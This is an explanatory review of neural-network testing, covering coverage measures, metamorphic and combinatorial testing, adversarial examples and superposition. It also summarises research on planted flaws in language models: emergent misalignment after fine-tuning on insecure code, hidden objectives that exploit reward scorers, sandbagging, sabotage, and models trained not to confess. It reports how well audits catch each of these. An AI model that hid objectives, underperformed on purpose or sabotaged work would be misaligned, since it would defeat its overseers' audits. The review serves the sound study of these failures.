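A tester whose search finds no failures has no rule for when to stop, and coverage is an attempt to provide one. Branch coverage, which testers use for ordinary software, is little help with a neural network. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that a single random input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested.

The same input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the simple units that make up the network. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage:

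neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons, whose outputs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If four of the outputs are above 0 and only one is above 0.75, coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75.

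The DeepXplore system uses this measure to generate tests. It starts with an image that several networks classify the same way, then changes the image in small gradient steps. The steps are chosen both to make one network classify the image differently from the others and to push an inactive neuron above the threshold. Constraints keep the image plausible, for example by allowing only a change in lighting.

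Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total and found thousands of errors, at an average rate of one a second on an ordinary laptop. One driving network correctly turned left on a bend but turned right, into the guard rail, when the image was slightly darker. The images DeepXplore generated reached about 34% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random images.

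These results show that DeepXplore finds errors, but not that coverage is the reason, because the system also searches directly for disagreement. A more basic weakness is that neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. Pei and colleagues describe a network that might mistake a face with a red nose for a car. Random tests would miss this error because random photographs rarely contain a red nose. But neuron coverage could miss it too. A photograph of a red car and another of a pale face could together activate the "red" neuron and the "nose" neuron, and the coverage score would not show that the combination was untested.

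### Does higher coverage find more faults?

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that high-coverage tests appeared to succeed because of the search for adversarial inputs, not because of the coverage. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, the 2019 paper also found no significant correlation between coverage and the error rate on natural inputs.

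Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link more directly. They gave two standard attacks an extra term that favored images that activated a layer's neurons more evenly, which raised coverage. They varied the term's weight and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative.

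Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with 44 of 64 correlations in that direction. Measured coverage also depended heavily on the threshold. For one network, the original 100 images covered 96% of the neurons at a threshold of 0 but only 0.16% at a threshold of 0.75.

This experiment shows that coverage is a poor goal for an adversarial search. As Harel-Canada and colleagues put more weight on coverage, the average attack success rate fell from 65% to 35%, though part of that drop is expected when a search has two goals. The researchers do not claim that coverage is useless, and the experiment is weaker evidence about collections of ordinary photographs, where higher coverage might still indicate more varied tests.

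*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) offers some support for this more favourable view. As Guo and colleagues describe the results, neuron coverage rose with the number of classes in a test suite, especially when there were few classes, but did not rise with the share of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage, which is based on how unusual the network's internal activity is compared with its activity on the training data, showed the reverse pattern. The two measures may therefore be useful for different purposes, but neither indicates when testing is complete.

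Newer measures also have problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* finds that NLC, a leading one, violates two basic principles: adding a test should never lower coverage, and the order of the tests should not matter. Without these properties, a tester cannot interpret a rising score as progress towards full coverage.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the link between this kind of coverage and robustness is generally weak. In the studies they review, gradient searches find more errors than coverage-guided ones, and retraining on the errors from one method does not fix those found by the other. They also report that researchers have hardly explored coverage for large language models, where recording billions of internal values would require a lot of computing resources.

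### Knowing the right answer

A program can generate a million images overnight, but testing a model on them requires a way to tell whether each answer is correct, which software testers call a test oracle. DeepXplore uses disagreement between networks as its oracle. If one driving network turns left and the others turn right, at least one of them is probably wrong. No person has to label the image, but the method misses any mistake that all the networks share.

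Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a label in a different way. The tester specifies how a change in the input should affect the answer, without specifying the answer itself. Blurring a road sign slightly should not change its meaning, and mirroring a photograph of a road should reverse the correct steering direction. If a model labels a sign "stop" before a slight blur and "yield" after it, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody has labelled the photograph.

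A model can pass such a test by being consistently wrong, for example by labelling both versions of a stop sign "yield". Testers therefore often begin with labelled images and check that the model's answer after the change still matches the original label.

Testers also have to be sure that the change preserves the correct answer. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, and enough blur makes any digit unreadable. Guo and colleagues describe a comparison of test generators in which the generated images often no longer matched their assigned labels. Automatic checks mostly agreed with people's judgements but worked less well on complex data and on unusual but valid images. Some reported failures will therefore be cases in which the model classified the changed image correctly and the label was wrong.

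### How combinations multiply

Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C apply one kind of damage at a time, but a camera on a moving car may produce images that are dark, blurred and noisy at once. A model that handles each problem separately may fail when they occur together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With 10 kinds of change at five levels each, including "no change", there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, settings for each image. Applying them all to 10,000 test images would take about 98 billion runs, or about three years at 1,000 runs a second.

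Software testers have long used combinatorial testing to reduce the number of tests. It assumes that most failures depend on only a few factors acting together, so it may be enough to test every pair of levels. In the example above, 40 settings have exactly one active change and 720 have exactly two. With the unaltered image, that makes 761 settings instead of 9.8 million.

Testers can reduce the number of tests further by covering many pairs in each one, since a single image with all ten changes covers 45 pairs. This works well for ordinary software, where an unusual combination of options is still a valid input. But if the tests use the five levels of each change equally often, an average image will have eight active changes and may no longer show anything recognisable.

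*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of tests with one or two changes to predict the results of tests with more. If the changes act independently, their accuracies can be multiplied. For example, a model that gets 90% of images right after one change, 80% after another and 70% after a third should get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, right after all three. But changes often interact, so TestifAI trains a small statistical model on the results from single changes and pairs to learn how.

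Arif and colleagues tried this on four image tasks and one language task. Three kinds of change at six levels each give 216 settings, of which TestifAI ran 91. They report an average accuracy error below 7% for predictions about groups of settings, and 60% to 80% fewer runs than exhaustive testing. The predictions were less reliable when all three changes were at least moderately severe, which is where testers might need them most. The error there reached about 11 percentage points on one task.

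The method also depends on single changes and pairs of changes revealing most of the important failures. If a model fails only when three particular changes occur together, tests with one or two changes will not reveal the failure. Arif and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running a modest number of tests with three changes as a check.

### Severe failures on recognisable inputs

A setting that ruins every image also ruins a model's accuracy, but this reveals little about the model. In *TESTNAV* (2026), Arif, Hartung and colleagues search for settings that greatly lower accuracy while keeping the images close to the originals. They keep a setting only if no other setting does at least as well on both counts and better on one.

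They tested an image classifier on all 1,296 combinations of four kinds of image change at six levels each, to find which settings met this standard. When they measured similarity by comparing the structure of each altered image with its original, 27 settings met it, and 18 of those involved more than one kind of change. Another measure, which compared the altered images with the originals as a group, also gave 27 settings, but 23 of those involved more than one kind of change. Tests of single changes would have missed most of the informative failures by either measure. The two lists also differ, so which failures count as informative depends partly on how the tester defines similarity.

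TESTNAV then tries to find these settings without running all 1,296. It keeps a varied group of promising settings, combines and alters them to create new ones, and repeats this with the best. On image, text and code tasks, it had to run between 36% and 89% of the settings to find all the informative ones. The saving is useful at the low end but small at the high end, and simpler searches were faster on some tasks.

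In the same experiment, Arif and colleagues also used several coverage measures to guide the search on the image task. The best measure divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. With it, the search found 90% of the target settings under one similarity measure and matched TESTNAV's 99% under the other. With a measure based on the most active neurons in each layer, the search found only about half under the first similarity measure. Coverage can evidently help a search in some cases, but a tester would not know beforehand which coverage measure to use.

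### Changing one feature at a time

Changes in blur and brightness are easy to program, but many changes that matter in practice affect a picture's content. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) used an image generator whose internal controls correspond roughly to separate features, such as glasses, eyebrows or lighting. Their system, Detect, works in three steps.

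1. It generates a face and calculates which controls have the most influence on the classifier's answer.
2. It changes those controls one at a time and records any large drop in the classifier's confidence.
3. It shows the images before and after the change to a vision-language model, which judges whether the change concerns the task.

A classifier for glasses should lose confidence when the glasses disappear, but if it loses as much confidence when only the eyebrows change, it is relying on an irrelevant feature.

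Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers that detected glasses with more than 99% accuracy. They had chosen the second for its reported resistance to irrelevant features, but 41% of its influential controls concerned the glasses, compared with 65% for the first. The first was also sensitive to eyebrow height and clothing, and the second to face width and lighting. Results on an ordinary test set had shown almost no sign of this difference.

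The percentages are approximate because the generator's controls do not separate features perfectly. For example, changing the eyebrows may also slightly alter the frame of the glasses. Detect also relies on one neural network to generate the tests and another to evaluate them. Chen and colleagues compared the second network's answers with those of paid online workers and found high agreement, but they warn that a general-purpose model may be unreliable in fields such as medicine, where deciding which features are relevant takes expert knowledge.

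They also retrained the first classifier on a mix of ordinary and generated images. Its accuracy on held-out difficult generated images rose from 93.5% to 100%, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 99.7%. But the held-out images came from the same generator as the new training images, so a fairer test, as with the Go programs, would be a new search against the retrained model, preferably with a different generator.

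## Experiments that train a known flaw into a language model

When a search finds no failures, testers cannot tell whether the model is sound or the search was poor. Researchers can separate these possibilities by deliberately training a flaw into a model. Because they know what they changed, they can measure how far the change spreads beyond the training examples and check whether testers who don't know about the flaw find it.

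### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, on 6,000 artificial coding tasks. In each example, a user asks for code, and the reply contains a security flaw but no comment or warning. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so on more than 80% of new coding tasks.

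The researchers then asked eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile to people, 20% of the time. These included recommendations to commit crimes and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

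Betley and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with three control groups. One learned from similar examples with secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. None of the three showed similar behaviour. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters, because insecure code harms only users who did not ask for it.

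The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, but the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports almost no effect in the smaller GPT-4o-mini. These figures depend on the scoring method. GPT-4o itself rated each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and the researchers counted coherent answers below 30 as misaligned. They chose the eight questions because they were likely to reveal the problem, so 20% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

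### Why tests of the trained task miss the effect

A company that wants to practise finding security flaws might train a model to write insecure code. It would naturally test the model on more coding tasks, and a model that produced insecure code 80% of the time would pass. The test would miss the broad effect because it would not include unrelated questions, such as how to rule the world. Inspecting the code in the training examples would not reveal the problem either, since one control group was trained on exactly the same code and did not show the broad effect.

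Standard safety tests can also miss emergent misalignment. Many check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and models fine-tuned on insecure code typically still refuse them. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment by training a small model on risky financial advice, but saw no strong sign of it on a well-known test made up of harmful requests. The model gave bad answers mostly to harmless questions.

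Even the eight unrelated questions can give a false negative. When Betley and colleagues asked for the answers in the form of Python code, every model they had trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers, including models that had seemed unaffected. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a larger test, EMERGE, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data and measured each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

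Δ = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The score is the rise in a behavior's rate divided by the largest rise possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Training on wrong mathematics also produced none but raised the deception score by 0.31. The models' deception rates were already between 46% and 70%, so 0.31 is a rise of about 9 to 17 percentage points.

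Scores on the eight questions still indicated the overall size of the change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but they indicated much less reliably which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

Some fine-tuned models also misbehave only under particular conditions, so they can pass a standard evaluation and still have the flaw.

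### Which training sets have broad effects?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI with many other kinds of data. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. The table combines their results with those of Betley and colleagues.

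| Training data | Broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | Yes |
| Insecure code that the user asked for | No |
| Secure code, or correct advice | No |
| Incorrect advice in any of the eight areas | Yes, more than for insecure code |
| Number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666 | Yes, most strongly when the questions resembled the training data |
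| Real coding tasks on which the model could cheat for reward | No, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Incorrect answers written by people | Only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned |

Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more broad misalignment than training on absurdly wrong advice. The misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a model by trial and error, rewarding wrong answers without showing it examples of them. Mixing in good data helped prevent it. According to Betley and colleagues, Wang's group found that broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure.

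The result was weaker for text written by people, and most of the other data came from language models, so a company that fine-tunes a model on its own imperfect records may face a smaller risk than the main experiments suggest. But accidental errors in those records could still be common enough, or similar enough to deliberate bad advice, to cause problems.

It is unclear how far the effect depends on the model. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found it in three families of models, including in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Betley and colleagues thought the effect grew with model size, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship. In their tests, the average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for the recent Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen3.8-27B result does not show that newer models are immune, because the fine-tuning method adjusted only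 some parts of each network and left an important part of most of that model's layers untouched. Ministral-3-14B also lost almost seven points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and data only once, so they did not measure the variation between random seeds.

### What changes inside the model?

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks that activity into features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour, though it may not be the only cause.

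Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. They also searched a million web documents from an open training dataset for text connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, the model learned to represent such characters from ordinary text, and bad advice in the fine-tuning data strengthens that representation in all contexts.

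In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that fine-tuning changes a model's whole character. For each of 822 requests, they recorded the model's internal activity before fine-tuning and measured how far it was from the average for the training examples. The closer a request was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 in the original models. The trend did not appear when they instead instructed a model to act as an evil character.

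The correlation of −0.73 makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 requests and from the layer that gave the best result, although many other layers gave similar ones. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

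The format of the training data matters as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, the effect fell by about half on average. They also identified a direction of internal activity associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned. A detector built for one kind of fine-tuning may therefore fail on another.

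These explanations may be partly compatible, because fine-tuning could strengthen a persona feature more on requests that resemble the training data than on others. Either way, testers could use the distance measure to start with the requests closest to the fine-tuning data instead of relying on a fixed list of eight.

The evidence on how easily developers can undo the damage is mixed. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with about 200 good examples. Rao and colleagues saw a faster recovery, after 40 examples, but then noticed that their good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the recovery disappeared. They studied a single model, so their result does not overturn that of Wang and colleagues, but it shows that the effect of superficial features of the data can look like a change in values.

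### Blind audits by people

Other researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting faults in the system that scored its answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective.

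This shows that people can sometimes uncover a hidden objective, but it is weak evidence of how often they would. Even if the teams were a random sample of competent auditors, three successes out of four give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the true success rate. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result covers only one flaw. The teams cannot repeat the audit with different tools because they now know the answer.

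*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and its partners, describes a harder audit that went badly. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also retrain the models, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

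The team that prepared the models was trying to beat the auditors, so it gave the models without a planted flaw odd but harmless habits to cause false alarms. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate because they had only ten models, across a practice round and the main round, and one auditing team.

An audit at Anthropic was much more successful. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two sound ones. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then reviewed the results without knowing which models were which, and classified all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right about one time in 32.

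The automated auditor's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had also recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these did not show up in averages over thousands of conversations. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores. But nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the audit is evidence only about obvious sabotage.

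### Automated audits

Unlike people, an automated auditor can repeat an audit without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that attempted the hidden-objective audit many times. It succeeded in 13% of single attempts, and in 42% when another program pooled the findings of many attempts. Anthropic had used the hidden-objective model while developing this agent, which may have inflated its score. A separate agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to read many suspicious conversations it produced.

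AuditBench, a test by Sheshadri and colleagues, covers more flaws. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring one country's interests. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that is now old. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

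With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The rate was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from examples of it and had been trained more effectively not to confess to it.

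These percentages do not measure how likely an audit is to judge a new model correctly. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure false alarms. A developer would also find ten guesses less useful than one.

False alarms were the main problem in a study of much simpler models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in 24 models that use 25 facts about a stroke patient to predict how the patient will fare, and mixed them with eight unaltered ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. But a program could check some of the problems it reported, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real irregularities that were too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that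 was not in the model.

The planted flaws were easy to trigger. One kind made the model underestimate the risk for a group making up 6% to 13% of patients. A random sample of 100 patients would include someone from even the smallest such group more than 99% of the time. A language model has vastly more possible inputs, and a flaw may affect a far smaller share of them.

### Does looking inside help?

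The audits give mixed evidence on the value of white-box testing. In Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, tools for examining the network's internals and searching its training data were key to the agent's success. Taylor and colleagues found that detectors that read the network's internal activity did better than black-box methods and flagged one of the flawed models, but also raised false alarms. In AuditBench, the three best tools were all black-box.

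One reason is that an auditor has to understand what a tool reveals. For one group of AuditBench models that criticised AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successes from one in 16 to eight in 16, because it revealed features about governance and regulation. For models that cheated on programming tests, it revealed features about the format of programming problems, but the auditor did not work out what they meant. A more capable auditor might have done so, which could change the ranking of the tools.

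These results also leave open the question raised by Srivastava's bounds on black-box testers. Those bounds concern failures that test inputs almost never trigger, whereas many of AuditBench's planted behaviours show up in ordinary conversation, where black-box testing is most likely to find them.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

The detection rate for planted flaws can be used to estimate how many natural flaws an audit missed, but the estimate depends on whether natural flaws are as easy to find. Suppose an auditor finds seven of ten planted flaws in a model and seven natural ones. If both kinds are equally likely to be found, the model probably has about ten natural flaws, and three remain undetected. If natural flaws are half as likely to be found, there are about 20, and 13 remain. The auditor can't tell from these results which estimate is closer.

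Planted flaws could be either easier or harder to find than flaws that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a network's internal activity, so planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually throughout training. The saboteurs at Anthropic were also easier to catch because their sabotage spread to some coding work outside the company. But Taylor and colleagues suggest that models deliberately trained to fool testers may be harder to catch than models that acquire the same fault by accident.

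This objection applies only partly to emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models on insecure code, and the models also gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, which they had not been trained to do. Experts surveyed before *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* appeared had not expected this. The broad effect is therefore closer to a natural flaw, although it came from artificial data. Betley and colleagues found it only because they asked questions unrelated to the training task.

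## Studies of the features inside a network

If testers knew which features a model responds to, they would rely less on guessing which questions to ask. They could group inputs by those features and use one test to represent each group.

### How one test could stand for many inputs

Suppose a digit classifier's answer depends only on which of 20 features, such as a closed loop at the top or a bar through the stem, are present in an image. Two images with the same combination of features would always get the same answer. There are 2^20 combinations, or about a million, so testing one image for each would show how the classifier treats all 10^1888 possible images. This is equivalence partitioning, except that the classes come from the network instead of a person's idea of what matters.

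Developers could also use a list of features to find a problem before any test reveals it. If they found that a skin cancer classifier had a feature for surgical ink, they would expect the classifier to fail in a clinic that doesn't use ink. A full enough account of how the features work together could support a mathematical proof about the model's behavior.

However, the tests cover every input only if the list of features is complete. If the classifier also uses a 21st feature that nobody has found, each of the million classes splits in two, and testing one half gives no evidence about the other. Real features also vary in strength, so the tester has to assume that inputs with similar feature values get similar answers.

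### Patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people

Experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) suggested that people might not recognise some of the features even if they had the list. The paper defined a feature as any function f that assigns a number f(x) to an image x. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, meaning f tends to be higher for the first class. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes small permitted changes to every image to push y × f(x) as low as possible.

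Suppose the average is 0.5. If the attacker can shift f by 0.1, the average falls only to 0.4. If they can shift it by 2, the average falls to −1.5, and the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training does not distinguish these two kinds of feature, because both help to predict the labels.

Ilyas and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of features by building new training sets. To make a "robust" set, they took an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until the network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original. The resulting image kept the original's label but contained mainly the features that the robust network used. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly resistant to attack. When they built the set using an ordinary network instead, a new network trained on it was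 accurate but had almost no resistance.

In another experiment, they altered each photograph slightly so that an ordinary network would put it in a chosen wrong class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, the training set looked like dogs labelled as cats. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
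|---|---|---|
| Original photographs with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Photographs altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Photographs altered towards a fixed wrong class, such as every dog towards "horse" | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising, because a network that learned only what people see in those images would call every dog in the test a horse and score close to 0%. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the small alterations contain patterns that help to classify new photographs, although they look like noise to people. Their account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Both networks learned from similar data, so they probably picked up many of the same patterns.

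### Objections to the 2019 account

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, reproduced the original paper's main results with their own code. Their criticisms concern what the results mean.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the small alterations might include faint traces of features people can see, such as a hint of whiskers on every image labelled "cat". When the labels are random, a network can learn from even a faint trace. Goh estimated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label experiment. He found no sign of the effect in the fixed-label version, where the visible features strongly indicate the wrong class.

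In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. He searched for changes that would fool one network while ten others kept giving the right answer. These changes fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Changes from a standard search fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with his changes, the resulting network classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly.

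Nakkiran also trained a network to distinguish nearly black images from nearly white ones, after giving 10% of the training images the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But the network also fitted the wrong labels, and changes of 0.01 were enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image. Overfitting, rather than any fragile pattern in the data, made the network this vulnerable.

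In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the bugs from a model will not be enough to make it robust.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) raised a later objection that is harder to answer. It tested whether the fragile patterns are useful to networks that learn without labels, for example by removing noise from pictures. The researchers trained networks this way on the non-robust images, then fitted a simple classifier to the networks' internal activity. On a small version of ImageNet, training with labels on the non-robust images gave 64.5% of the accuracy that natural images gave. The figure was 14.1% for learning to remove noise and 7.4% for a method that learns to match altered copies of the same picture. The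 robust images remained useful under every method. Li and colleagues therefore regard the fragile patterns as shortcuts specific to one way of training. They also found that networks trained on the "robust" images had little resistance to stronger attacks.

The patterns may also have some meaning to people. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people asked to guess which label a computer would give an adversarial image did better than chance on most images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features are easier to interpret than they look because they are closely connected to robust ones.

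Classifiers trained with labels use these patterns, which matters more to a tester than whether the patterns count as real features. If a tester groups test images by properties that people can name, the network will not treat the images in each group alike.

### More features than dimensions

Another explanation of adversarial examples starts from how a network stores its features. A layer with 400 units produces 400 numbers for each input, which we can picture as a point in a 400-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space. If the features' directions were all at right angles to each other, the network could read each feature without interference from the others, but it could represent only 400 features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small artificial networks that represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called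 superposition.

The cost of superposition is interference. When the network reads one feature, the target, it also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it:

reading = a + o₁a₁ + o₂a₂ + o₃a₃ + …

Here a is the target's activity, a₁ is the activity of another feature, and o₁ is how much that feature's direction overlaps with the target's. In 400 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.05.

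Suppose 1,000 other features each overlap the target by 0.05. Most of them are inactive most of the time, because any one photograph contains few of the things a network can recognise. If five are fully active, they add 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the reading, which the network can filter out by treating any reading below 0.3 as zero. But if all 1,000 are active at a level of 0.02, they add 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1.0, as much as the target would add if it were fully active.

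Ordinary inputs almost never activate many overlapping features at once, but an attacker can choose an input that does. The effects of these features then add up, just as tiny changes to many pixels add up to fool a linear classifier.

Superposition might also explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. Many respond to several unrelated properties, which is another reason to doubt neuron coverage. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a network can have such neurons without superposition, because its features may be at right angles to one another but not line up with the neurons.

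### Does interference cause adversarial examples?

In the artificial networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their networks compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. Rare features seldom interfere with each other, so a network can represent more of them. Gorton and Lewis therefore varied the amount of superposition by training 30 networks on data with rarer or more common features. They then attacked each network with input changes a tenth the size of an average input.

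Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension. It dipped when features formed opposite pairs, so their arrangement also matters. Making networks less vulnerable through adversarial training also reduced the number of features per dimension.

The evidence from a real image classifier is weaker. Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, the tool Wang and colleagues used to find the "toxic persona" feature. They reasoned that the autoencoder should reconstruct activity more accurately when there is less superposition. Its reconstructions were better for versions of ResNet18 with more adversarial training. A strong attack on the ordinary version also raised the average number of active features in its last stage from 126 to 351.

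Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness, so they cannot say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes. Shi and colleagues note that something other than superposition might have made the robust networks easier to reconstruct. They also cite Bereska and colleagues (2025), who estimated the number of features differently and found that it can rise as a network becomes more robust.

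Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more precise prediction. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most. This rule let them check whether an attack had fooled the network or really changed the correct answer. The network had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. If W is the matrix of weights leading into this layer, and u and v are the directions that the network reads as evidence for the true class and the wrong one, then the most effective small change to the input is proportional to

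Wᵀ(v − u)

A tester can calculate the predicted direction of the change from the weights without running a search. The changes that a standard search found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the prediction, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

The experiments also suggested why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. That figure rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

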